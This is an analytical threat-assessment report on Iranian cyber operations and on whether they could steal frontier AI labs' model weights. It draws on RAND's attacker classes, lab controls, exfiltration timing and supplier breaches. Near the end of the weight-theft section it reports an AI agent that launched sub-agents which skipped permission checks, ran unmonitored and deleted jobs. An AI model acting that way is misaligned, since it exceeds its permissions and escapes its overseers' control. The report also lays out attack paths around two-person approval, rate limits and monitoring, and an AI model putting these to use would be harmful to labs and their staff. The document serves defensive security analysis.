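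The companies also restrict access to their best models. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times with GPT-6 Astra would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. But a whole intrusion needs hundreds of answers, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Anthropic found that a Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

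For hardened targets, the most important gap in the evidence is whether a model can avoid detection. The institute's earlier simulated networks had no penalty for setting off alarms, and nobody was defending Zero Energy. Irregular's shorter exercises include a set on evading detection, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of those 22 at least once, but they are brief tasks with clear goals. Nobody has published a test in which a model had to stay hidden for weeks while skilled defenders searched for it and changed the network in response.

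Suppose an attack takes 30 steps and each has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that somebody acts on. The chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. At 1% per step, it rises to 74%. Even at the 5% rate, an attacker who uses cheap AI to try this against 100 companies would get into about 21 of them, which is a serious problem for companies in general. An attacker who wants one particular company is worse off, because after the first alarm its defenders know what to look for.

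Defenders gain from AI too, because they can use the best closed models to search their own software for flaws several months before open-weight models reach the same level. The benefit depends on how fast they fix what they find. A company that patches within days can use those months well, but a small water utility may still have the same exposed controllers a year later. AI could therefore make Iran considerably more dangerous to soft targets while changing much less for hardened ones.

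The second argument is more convincing about Iran's rank, because no evidence shows Iran gaining more from AI than Russia or China. But a company under attack cares about what Iran's hackers can do, not how they rank. If a model lets a small IRGC contractor find one exploitable flaw in a VPN gateway, the contractor becomes a threat to companies that could ignore it in 2024, even if China has already found 50. That seems likely within a year or two, given what the Chinese-speaking team did with models that were not the best available.

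### What would show that Iran had moved up a class

A single Iranian zero-day would be weak evidence of a working research programme, since the group might have bought it or been lucky. Two or three in a year, in different products and that Iranian groups clearly had before the fixes came out, would suggest such a programme. Repeated attacks within a day of a fix, before anyone had published demonstration code, would also suggest one.

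Better stealth would be harder to see but more important. The clearest sign would be an Iranian group spending months inside an organisation known for constant monitoring, without causing an outage or leaving a server open. Another would be a group replacing all its exposed malware within days of a published report, as the Russian operation's system was designed to do. AI may have made such quick replacement practical even for complex malware such as UNC1860's kernel drivers.

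The test for industrial attacks is whether the hackers can reach controllers that aren't exposed to the internet. CyberAv3ngers has probed FortiGate firewalls, which suggests that it may want to, but a successful attack through a well-maintained firewall would take more skill than changing the settings of an internet-exposed refrigerator.

More attacks, better English and more AI software on Iranian servers would be weak evidence of greater skill, because Iran can have all of these without getting better at breaking into hardened networks. AI may also make it harder to tell who carried out a sophisticated attack. Anthropic warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, and Recorded Future expects AI-written code to remove clues such as programming habits and working hours. Analysts would then depend more on reused servers and keys, which Iranian groups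 have often left behind.

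## Could Iranian operators steal a frontier lab's model weights?

Iran's hackers would probably fail to steal a frontier lab's weights with the skills they have shown so far. They could plausibly take over an employee's laptop or email account, but they would also have to reach the few closely guarded servers that hold the weights, gain read access to the files, and copy out a terabyte or more before anyone noticed.

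### RAND's framework

The most detailed public framework for judging such a theft comes from Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. They list 38 attack vectors, each a different way for attackers to get closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- Running unauthorised code, for instance through a zero-day (4 vectors)
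- Compromising existing credentials (4)
- Undermining the access control system itself (4)
- Bypassing the main security system, for instance by finding a less secure copy (3)
- Attacks specific to AI, such as training an imitation on a model's answers (5)
- Unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps (3)
- Physical access, from planted devices to a military takeover (7)
- Supply chain attacks (3)
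- Human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion (5)

Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies. They then sorted attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each security level should usually stop operations in the class with the same number.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with |
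|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable hacker | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
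| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100, including spies and people who can break into buildings | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access and infrastructure built over decades |

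SL1 amounts to ordinary commercial security. At SL2, a lab keeps its weights only on servers and protects access to them with hardware keys. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security, and a rule that several people must approve sensitive access. SL4 requires four layers and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers and a completely isolated network for all weights except those in production use.

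In 2024 Nevo and colleagues considered SL5 impossible with the technology then available. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that a lab could now use proven technology to build an SL5 facility for running trained models. The facility's fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access would suit national security work better than a popular chatbot.

### Two cautions about the scores

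Nevo and colleagues scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of operation. A 1 means that a single operation using that vector against a single target has at most a 20% chance of success, and a 5 means the chance is more than 80%. The table gives some of the scores that matter most for Iran as percentages.

| Vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Iran's public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Routine |
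| Flaws that already have a fix | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Routine |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | One unconfirmed candidate |
| Zero-days at scale | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | None |
| Less secure copies of sensitive data | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Old email and stray credentials, but no weights |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% | None; a fake applicant only delivered malware |

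The classes describe operations rather than countries. A state that can run an OC5 operation also sends cheap phishing emails, and Nevo and colleagues put even experienced hackers in OC1 when they attack completely at random. By that standard, much of Pioneer Kitten's scanning for vulnerable VPN gateways is OC1 or OC2 work, even if the group could run a more capable operation given a year to focus on one company.

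The scores are also for attacks on an average technology company at SL1, and an attack counts as a success even if it only brings the attackers closer to the weights. The top score for social engineering therefore means that an OC3 operation can very probably trick someone at an ordinary company into giving away something useful. Its chance of stealing the weights from a well-defended lab is far lower.

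Nevo and colleagues identify eight vectors as probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible above that. They are:

- planting backdoors in access control products
- reconstructing a model by querying it
- side-channel attacks, which read data from signals that equipment leaks
- evading physical access controls
- breaking into protected hardware
- armed break-ins
- getting an agent hired
- using leverage over the organisation

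Five of these still have only a 20–40% chance of success at OC4. The study's table also lists a ninth, military takeover, which becomes feasible only at OC5. None of the Iranian operations described so far used any of the nine, so Iran would have to do something new to benefit from them.

The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scores for Iran's usual methods are therefore more reliable than those for a well-resourced state.

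### Where Iran fits

Most Iranian operations look like OC3. Iran's small contractor teams match the ten-person team size that Nevo and colleagues chose for that class. The groups get in through phishing, published vulnerabilities and suppliers' logins, which already work well for OC3 operations against an average company. They have not shown the ready supply of zero-days that distinguishes OC4.

But some Iranian operations exceed OC3 in other ways. Pioneer Kitten spent about 21 months attacking one infrastructure operator, while an OC3 operation lasts several months. Iranian hackers also have their government's protection, which criminals usually lack. UNC1860 supplies other teams with access they would struggle to get themselves. Nevo and colleagues give "many foreign intelligence agencies" as examples of OC4, but they say a class's definition takes precedence over its examples.

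A top-priority operation could go further. Iran's leaders could assign Charming Kitten to deceive employees, Nimbus Manticore to move through the network and UNC1860 to keep the access hidden. Iran could supply a hundred people and $10 million if it wanted one company's secrets badly enough. The IRGC and MOIS would have to cooperate closely, which would be difficult given their divided organisation, and the combined team would still lack a proven supply of zero-days. The team would probably rank at the lower end of OC4, with OC4's staff and time but OC3's exploits.

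Nothing in the public record puts Iran in OC5. That would require a thousand specialists with techniques years ahead of public knowledge. The Equation Group had such techniques when it hid malware inside hard drives. Nevo and colleagues cite an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, which is less than the $1 billion ceiling for a single OC5 operation. A single hidden Iranian team could raise the estimate within OC4 but wouldn't amount to an OC5 programme.

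The scores date from 2024, before AI could help much with finding vulnerabilities. Nevo and colleagues marked seven attack vectors as likely to change very quickly, including social engineering and all the attacks specific to AI, but not the search for zero-days. The zero-day score now looks most in need of revision, and AI help with finding vulnerabilities would benefit a team with few specialists.

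### From a first foothold to the weights

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten controls on its model weights, so its defences are a useful example of what attackers would face.

The attackers first need a foothold, either malware on a work computer or control of an internet-facing device. Anthropic allows employees' devices to run only pre-approved software, which can block malware however it arrives. Iranian groups have broken into aerospace and defence companies, but no published investigation shows them getting past a strict list of approved software. Nimbus Manticore's validly signed files might get past a looser list.

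To log in as an Anthropic employee, attackers would need a hardware security key and, for the systems that hold weights, a device that Anthropic manages. No Iranian group is publicly known to have beaten that combination. Attackers who already control an approved computer can wait for its owner to log in and then reuse the login token. One of the Iranian hackers Anthropic caught had designed tools to do this. Anthropic limits what attackers gain by making privileged cloud users log in again every hour and rejecting sensitive requests from outside approved networks. Attackers would therefore have to keep working through the victim's computer, where the security team is most likely to see them.

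Labs separate the systems that hold model weights from those used for email and office work. Iran's record against this kind of separation is mixed. Nimbus Manticore broke out of restricted virtual desktops and into neighbouring parts of its victims' networks. At the infrastructure operator, Pioneer Kitten reached systems next to the restricted network but apparently never entered it, despite having many months to try. Even Russia's SVR, which got into Microsoft by guessing a password, is known to have reached only email, some source code and internal systems.

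An employee can use a model without being able to copy its weights. RAND notes that most uses don't require full read access to the weights, so a lab can put them behind an interface that returns only the model's answers. At Anthropic, a second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights.

No Iranian group is publicly known to have got past two-person approval, but some have used techniques that could help them do it. Pioneer Kitten asked victims to exempt its tools from their security rules, hoping a busy employee would agree. Nimbus Manticore read old messages to learn what a company's genuine password-reset requests looked like. A request for weights from an engineer's hijacked account could look just as ordinary, so the second person needs to check it with the engineer through a separate channel.

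Approval rules also fail if attackers take over the system that enforces them, much as Handala took over Stryker's device management. A lab has to make sure no single administrator can switch off the rules. Otherwise, a thief could get around them by compromising one administrator.

### Copying out a terabyte

RAND observed in 2024 that the weights of frontier models already took up terabytes, which makes theft easier to detect. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte. Copying it over a 100 Mbit/s connection takes about 22 hours.

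| Speed of the copy | 1 terabyte (8 bits per parameter) | 2 terabytes (16 bits per parameter) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 44 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 19 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 185 days |

This is why labs restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold their weights. A limit gives the security team more time to notice the copying, though it doesn't stop it. Suppose the team has a 10% chance of spotting the theft each day. The thieves would have about a 39% chance of finishing a nine-day copy unnoticed, and about a 1 in 18,000 chance of finishing one that took 93 days. The real difference would be smaller because slow transfers are harder to spot than fast ones.

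Iran's hackers have handled this much data before. By 2021 IBM had found almost 2 terabytes of compressed data stolen by Charming Kitten, but the group had gathered it over years and didn't have to send it through a single guarded network exit. MuddyWater's week inside a Korean electronics manufacturer would have been too short to copy 1 terabyte at 10 Mbit/s. Pioneer Kitten's 21 months of access would have been enough even at 1 Mbit/s, but only at a company with weak monitoring.

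How a lab enforces the limit also matters. Anthropic describes its limits as network-level restrictions, so attackers who gained control of the network equipment might be able to lift them. SL4 calls for limits built into hardware, which attackers can't change with a stolen administrator account.

### Which attackers the labs claim to stop

Anthropic says that it protects its weights against most attackers who don't work for a state, including criminal gangs, activists and corporate spies. These protections belong to ASL-3, the stricter of its two current tiers of safeguards. The February 2026 report excludes three kinds of attacker:

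- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new attack techniques or a compromised insider
- about ten other groups with state-level backing that can build new attacks around zero-days
- sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access

Anthropic widened the last exclusion in May 2025. It had previously covered only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. ASL-3 therefore requires somewhat less protection than SL3, which should also stop a disgruntled senior researcher.

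The position had not changed by August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's next report. Anthropic still excluded state attackers with new chains of zero-days and added that no frontier developer could currently stop them. Anthropic is well placed to judge its own defences, but it presumably can't inspect its competitors'.

It isn't clear whether Iran is among the excluded attackers. An Iranian team that deliberately went after Anthropic would count as a state programme targeting the company, even if it used only phishing and published flaws. But elsewhere in the February report, Anthropic says the excluded states have capabilities like new zero-day chains, which Iran hasn't shown.

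A lab that can keep out the best criminal gangs should also keep out most Iranian operations, because both use the same methods. Anthropic does not promise to withstand an Iranian team that studies the company for a year, recruits an employee or obtains a zero-day.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, recommends a higher industry-wide standard, roughly in line with SL4, for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or automate the work of top research teams. SL4 would stop most OC4 operations, and so probably most of the best operations Iran could mount. But Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Its own plan includes ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers.

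OpenAI has published less about which attackers it expects to stop. In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it tightened the protection and encryption of the model's weights and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new rules, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption and tighter access controls for the model's checkpoints (saved copies of its weights). Its safety overview doesn't name a class of attacker these measures should stop.

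Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is aiming for SL3 or SL4. Encryption, for example, protects stored weights, but a server has to decrypt them to run the model. They are exposed there unless the lab uses confidential computing, which protects data in use. Nevo and colleagues require it at SL4. A 2025 critique of the company's safety policy, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already asked OpenAI to say which attackers it did and didn't plan to withstand.

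Frontier labs share no common security standard that would settle whether Iranian operators could steal their model weights. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) describe the companies' security commitments as voluntary and their approaches as inconsistent. They compare four ways of governing AI security and expect only government-enforced standards to offer a high level of protection, including against states.

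Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder, according to the August commentary. Labs keep adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences mature. Stealing weights also becomes more attractive as labs close off easier ways to misuse or imitate their models.

### Shortcuts for a weaker attacker

**An insider** would save Iran the most work. Suppose each of the five steps has a 50% chance of success. If the insider already works in the protected environment, only the last two steps remain, permission and copying, and the overall chance rises from 3% to 25%. Nevo and colleagues give bribery and extortion a 60–80% chance at both OC3 and OC4, and the experts they consulted broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

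Iran has some advantages in recruiting an insider at a lab. Charming Kitten is good at winning strangers' trust, and the IRGC could threaten an employee's relatives in Iran. But recruiting an employee means revealing the plan to someone who may report it. Two-person approval is also meant partly to prevent a single corrupt employee from stealing the weights, so Iran would need either two recruits or one who could deceive a colleague.

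**A badly protected copy** is probably Iran's best chance without an insider. Labs need their weights for training, research, internal use and serving customers, and each use can create another copy. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as directly. If an engineer leaves a copy on a poorly monitored test server, attackers may be able to skip the hardest steps. This would suit Pioneer Kitten, which has spent years finding neglected systems.

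Anthropic uses technical controls to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems. RAND cites news reports that leading models from Meta and Mistral had leaked and could not be recovered, though it considers one of the two cases debatable.

**Buying exploits or access** would help mainly with the early steps. Nevo and colleagues use $500,000 as an illustrative price for an exploit that takes over Chrome remotely. At that price, an OC3 budget of $1 million would buy two and an OC4 budget of $10 million would buy 20, if Iran could find a willing seller. Such an exploit could give Iran access to an engineer's computer, but Iran would still have to get a request for the weights approved and get around the limit on outgoing data.

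Criminals also sell access to companies they have broken into. Pioneer Kitten has been a supplier in this market, giving ransomware gangs access to its own victims. It could plausibly buy an employee's stolen login, but it would still have to get past the security key and managed device.

People can also mistake being able to use a model for having its weights. In April 2026 contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that let them use several Anthropic models, including the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview, which was available to them for roughly two weeks. The August commentary reports that they never reached the weights. They could ask the model questions only until Anthropic found out and cut them off, which it did within 90 minutes. A thief with the weights could run the model indefinitely, without safeguards or monitoring.

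**Another state could help** Iran by supplying the zero-days it lacks. Russia or China could also share access to a lab that it had already broken into. But a state that can steal a frontier lab's weights has strong reasons to keep its method secret, because a clumsy Iranian operation could expose it. Russia's Turla took what it wanted from OilRig without permission, which suggests limited trust between the two countries' hackers. A copy of the weights would be easier to share than a method, so Iran might receive weights that someone else had stolen.

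Iran could also try to imitate a model instead of stealing it, by collecting large numbers of its answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Nevo and colleagues give distillation only a 20–40% chance of success at both OC3 and OC4, and a successful attempt would take roughly 10,000 transcripts or more, according to the August commentary. Training the imitation also requires chips, which Iran struggles to buy.

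These alternatives affect how hard Iran would try. Stolen weights would save it the cost of training, which RAND put at a reported $78 million for GPT-4. But Iran can already download open-weight models that are some months behind the best closed ones at hacking. It might reasonably decide that a lead of a few months did not justify a year of its best teams' time. That would change if a lab had a model with dangerous abilities that no open model was likely to match soon.

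### Why trying again helps less than it seems

If each of the five steps has a 50% chance of success, a single attempt succeeds 0.5⁵ of the time, or about 3%. The chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)²⁰, or about 47%. Nevo and colleagues make the same general point that a class of attack that rarely works can still be likely to succeed eventually if enough attackers try it.

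Fifty percent is probably too high for the last two steps, where Iran has no publicly known success. If each of those had a 10% chance and the first three stayed at 50%, one attempt would have about a 0.1% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeded would be about 2.5%.

The attempts wouldn't be independent either, because a lab that detects one can change its defences. It can block the attackers' servers, reset accounts, search for the same malware elsewhere and warn the employees they approached. If the first attempt had a 3% chance of success and each failure halved the chance of the next, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded would be about 6%.

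Some obstacles also stay the same from one attempt to the next. Suppose the 50% chance at the approval step means outsiders don't know whether the lab's approval system has a weakness. Then either every attempt gets through that step or none does, and the chance of success over 20 attempts drops from 47% to 36%. If all five steps work like this, 20 attempts are no better than one, and the chance stays at 3%.

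Attackers also learn from their attempts. They lose almost nothing when nobody reports a phishing email, and they may learn from it who works with the weights. Iran has several groups with separate tools and servers, so exposing one doesn't necessarily expose the others. Iran could also spread its attempts over several labs, which would make the attempts closer to independent unless the labs shared what they saw.

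All of this depends on how much the labs notice, and even a careful lab can miss activity on its most sensitive systems. The August commentary describes an Anthropic employee giving an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and none of them was monitored. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted many jobs. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, but its monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of such clusters. An intruder who was careful not to break anything might have gone unnoticed for longer, though Iranian groups have often not been that careful.

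## What Iran could reach at an AI developer: staff, suppliers and peripheral systems

As of early December 2026, no public report describes an Iranian break-in at a frontier lab. That is fairly good evidence that Iran hasn't wiped a lab's computers or published its files, since Handala would have announced it, but much weaker evidence against quiet theft. In early 2023 hackers got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and stole details about the design of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board, but not the public, until the *New York Times* reported the breach the following year, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. An Iranian group that read one researcher's mail for a month could easily have gone unreported too.

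Iran's usual methods suit a lab's peripheral systems, meaning everything outside the protected environment that holds the weights. The table lists the main ones.

| Exposed part | Iranian method that fits | What the attackers would gain | Does it lead towards the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal email and phones | Fake login pages, simple phone malware | Private messages, contacts, material to leak | Indirectly, by helping to deceive colleagues |
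| Work accounts | Fake job offers, stolen sessions | Documents, chats, some code | Yes, but the hardest steps remain |
| Contractors and data-labelling firms | Fake job offers, stolen logins | Training methods, workers' personal data | Seldom |
| Analytics and support suppliers | Phishing the supplier's staff | Customers' names and addresses | No |
| Software that developers install | None shown in public | Code running on developers' machines | Possibly |
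| Public websites | Published flaws | Defacement, false announcements | Only if the site shares a network with internal systems |
| Customer accounts and API keys | Stolen passwords, false sign-ups | Customers' data, use of the models | No |
| Leased data centres | Phishing administrators, attacks on cooling equipment | Outages | Possibly, through the administrators |

### Staff and their accounts

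Chinese hackers have already exploited people's trust in lab employees. A China-aligned group posed as an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal the logins of AI policy experts, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026). The hackers wanted the experts' cloud accounts, according to *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The targets worked outside Anthropic, so its security team had little chance of seeing the messages.

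Charming Kitten had done something very similar in June 2025. Check Point Research found that the group sent some of its messages to Israeli technology professionals over WhatsApp, posing as an assistant to a technology executive or researcher. It would need to change very little to approach a lab's researchers, some of whom probably know professors it wrote to.

Finding the right people would also be easy. In September 2026 Anthropic described an Iran-linked account that used Claude to compile "targeting handbooks" on American naval forces. The material included names of personnel taken from the captions of public military photographs, according to Prokerala's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026). AI researchers are much easier to find than sailors because they sign papers, speak at conferences and often list their employer online.

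A researcher's personal account would probably contain family details, travel plans and messages to colleagues. These would help an attacker write a convincing request to someone with access to the servers that hold the model weights, but would not provide that access themselves. A hacked phone could also reveal its owner's location, which would be more useful for intimidation than for stealing weights.

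Work accounts are more valuable and harder to take over, but Iranian hackers are already targeting software engineers with deep access to company networks, according to Unit 42 research described in a CNN story carried by KTVZ, an American television station. One lure, according to Gulf News' *Hackers are using fake job offers and infected video apps*, was an advertisement, apparently written with AI, for a "senior software engineer" at an American airline. Engineers at frontier labs presumably hear from genuine recruiters often, so a fake approach wouldn't stand out.

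If the malware ran on a lab's computer, the hackers could read whatever the employee using it could open, such as design documents, chat channels and parts of the codebase. To steal the weights, they would still need a second employee's approval and a way past the limits on outgoing data.

### Contractors and suppliers

The 2026 breach at Mercor shows how much a lab can lose through a company it doesn't control. Mercor, a $10 billion startup, recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026).

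The hackers reached Mercor by poisoning LiteLLM, a free program for connecting to AI models. In a poisoning attack, hackers slip malicious code into a new version of a program that many companies use, and each company that installs that version runs the code itself. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic started investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). One lawsuit covered more than 40,000 people. Recorded Future later found LiteLLM on CyberAv3ngers' servers, but nothing connects that finding to the Mercor breach.

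OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers among the exposed material. The screenshots could be the more serious loss for the labs. Each shows one task and perhaps its grading instructions, so a few thousand could reveal which skills a lab is trying to teach its next model and what the lab considers a good answer.

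Data suppliers don't need a lab's weights, so breaching one rarely brings an attacker closer to them. It can let the attacker use the models, as when contractors obtained a key to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Iran is not publicly known to have inserted malicious code into a popular program, but it wouldn't need to do that to breach a supplier. Specialists who do occasional paid work for strangers online are natural targets for a fake job offer, and many of them probably use their own computers.

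The hackers who breached Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, needed even less skill. They got in by sending phishing text messages, according to TechNadu's *Mixpanel Breach Exposes Limited OpenAI API User Analytics Data*, and exported customer data. Mixpanel discovered the theft on 9 November 2025. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and organisation IDs, but no passwords or conversations, according to Bitdefender's *OpenAI Breach Alert*. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and widened its security reviews of suppliers.

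OpenAI notified all the affected users at the same time, but at first it publicly described them only as users of its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. In December it clarified in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) that they also included a limited number of ChatGPT users, some of whom had only asked OpenAI for help. A list like this would be very useful to Charming Kitten because it identifies people who use OpenAI's models at work, and the group could believably approach them with a fake security notice from OpenAI.

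Handala has recently shown what an Iranian group can do with a small supplier. The Jerusalem Post's *Handala hackers steal US inmate data, send bomb threats across multiple states* reports that on 16 November 2026 the group told Reuters it had sent bomb threats to American prisons. The threat appeared on inmates' tablets in three county jails in Texas, Iowa and Oklahoma. Handala also provided about 130 gigabytes of data, including nearly 1,300 recordings of what seem to be inmates' calls.

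Officials at two of the jails said that Prodigy Solutions, which provides their technology, had told them about a security incident that day. Handala says it compromised three suppliers. Prodigy would neither confirm nor deny a breach, and the head of Tech Friends, another company Handala named, said the hackers hadn't targeted it. Even so, the group evidently reached several jails at once and could display its own messages on their screens. If Handala compromised a lab's customer-support supplier, it could send messages to the lab's users in a similar way.

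Tenable cites Symantec's finding that MuddyWater was also in the networks of an American software company, a bank and an airport in the weeks before the war began in February 2026. The software company's name isn't public, nor is what its customers use its products for.

### The software that developers install

OpenAI had two near misses in 2026 involving software that its developers relied on. One involved Axios, a developer tool. OpenAI traced the problem to an automated workflow that fetched whichever version of a component carried a certain label, instead of one fixed version, and had no minimum waiting period for new releases. When hackers published a malicious release, the workflow could fetch it before anyone noticed the problem. This potentially exposed the material OpenAI uses to sign its applications, though OpenAI found no sign of misuse.

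The second attack, on a set of components called TanStack, affected OpenAI's signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI had to re-sign all its applications and give Mac users until 12 June to update, according to its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*. The company found no malware signed in its name, and customers' passwords and API keys were safe.

A stolen signing key would have been useful to Nimbus Manticore, which hid its malware in an altered Zoom installer and obtains valid signatures for its files. With OpenAI's key, it could have distributed a fake ChatGPT application that computers accepted as genuine.

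Malicious software components come closer to the model weights than any other supplier attack, because they run on developers' machines and the servers that build a lab's software. A company that installs every new release immediately fixes known flaws quickly but is among the first to run a poisoned release. Waiting a few days to install ordinary releases, but not urgent security fixes, is a reasonable compromise.

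### Websites, customer accounts and data centres

Iranian hackers have experience exploiting published flaws in public websites. If a lab hosts its website separately from its internal systems, a break-in would let them deface it or post a false announcement, which would embarrass the lab briefly. A neglected site that still connects to internal systems is more dangerous. Iranian hackers got into the US Navy's unclassified network through such a site.

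Customer accounts are the one part of the labs that Iranian hackers have certainly reached, because anyone can sign up. If they steal someone else's account or API key, the real customer gets the bill and the blame, and they may be able to read that customer's past conversations, which can include business plans or unpublished code. Otherwise they get only the model's answers, and only until the lab cancels the account or key.

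Labs also lease computing power in other companies' data centres. Iranian hackers could try to phish those companies' administrators, who may control the machines that run a lab's models. Whether that would expose the model weights depends on how well the lab encrypts them and whether it has to trust the data centre's staff.

Disrupting a data centre would fit Iran's recent activity better. The attackers who changed the defrost settings in French supermarkets in October 2026 worked through refrigeration controllers, and data centres also depend on industrial cooling equipment. If its controllers were open to the internet, an attacker might be able to overheat a hall and force the operator to shut down the computers, which would interrupt a training run. A competent operator keeps these controllers off the internet and has separate temperature alarms, so the risk is probably greater at hastily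 built sites. Iranian hackers are not publicly known to have disrupted a data centre this way.

Iran can also damage data centres without hacking them. In March 2026 it threatened the offices and infrastructure of American technology companies including Google, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle. Tenable couldn't tell whether the threats meant cyberattacks or physical ones, but strikes that hit data centres in the Gulf had already caused an Amazon Web Services outage in the region. Recorded Future (2026) describes Iran's long-standing approach as a mixture of military, cyber and proxy attacks. A lab that leases computers within range of Iranian missiles therefore faces a physical risk that better cybersecurity wouldn't reduce.

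### Harm without the weights

A leak could hurt a lab even if it contained no technical secrets. Handala got worldwide attention by leaking the FBI director's personal emails, many of them more than ten years old. Private messages in which a lab's executives argued about safety, politics or a competitor would be far more newsworthy. They could also affect Anthropic's share price, now that the company is listed. Handala could mix forgeries with the genuine messages, and the lab would have trouble denying the forgeries without confirming the rest.

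Destroying data would take more access, but hackers who had that access would not need great skill. Stryker needed about four weeks to recover fully after Handala wiped its devices. A lab that lost its laptops, internal documents and records of experiments for that long could fall behind its competitors, even if the weights and the training computers were untouched. The damage would depend mainly on the lab's backups and on whether the hackers could order the wipe from one administrator's account.

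Threatening staff requires the least access. Handala's bomb threats in the jails worked because they appeared on a device that people used every day, and a message in a lab's internal chat would be at least as frightening. Hackers could get home addresses by breaching a payroll or travel supplier. Employees with relatives in Iran are the most exposed, because the IRGC can carry out a threat there. Some employees might leave the company, and a few might cooperate.

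### Why research ideas are harder to protect

Iranian hackers could also steal research ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on model weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include a new model architecture, a way of cleaning training data and a method of improving a model after its main training.

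A lab can keep its weights on a few servers, but its ideas are harder to confine because researchers have to discuss them. A training method may exist as code on a laptop, in a document, in slides for executives and in the memory of the people who developed it. A hacker can steal the code or the document, and a friendly stranger at a conference can get a researcher to describe the method. In 2023, hackers entered an OpenAI forum where employees discussed such ideas.

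Ideas also take up very little data. A 300-word description of a training method is about 2 kilobytes. At 1 Mbit/s, copying a 1-terabyte model takes 93 days, while copying the description takes less than a fiftieth of a second. Limits on outgoing data, one of the best protections for weights, are therefore useless for protecting ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend. They note that the attention mechanism behind today's language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

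They list 44 attack vectors in the nine categories that RAND had used for weights. Six are new:

- poisoning training data so that a model later gives away secrets
- former employees
- drawing ideas out of people in conversation
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder

The 20 experts RAND consulted thought even amateurs (OC1) could use several vectors, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, social engineering and attacks on software suppliers. These methods depend more on defenders' mistakes than on attackers' skill. The experts were most worried about human intelligence, particularly employees who give something away in casual conversation. Coding assistants with access to the whole codebase are another risk, because they may show employees work from projects they aren't supposed to see.

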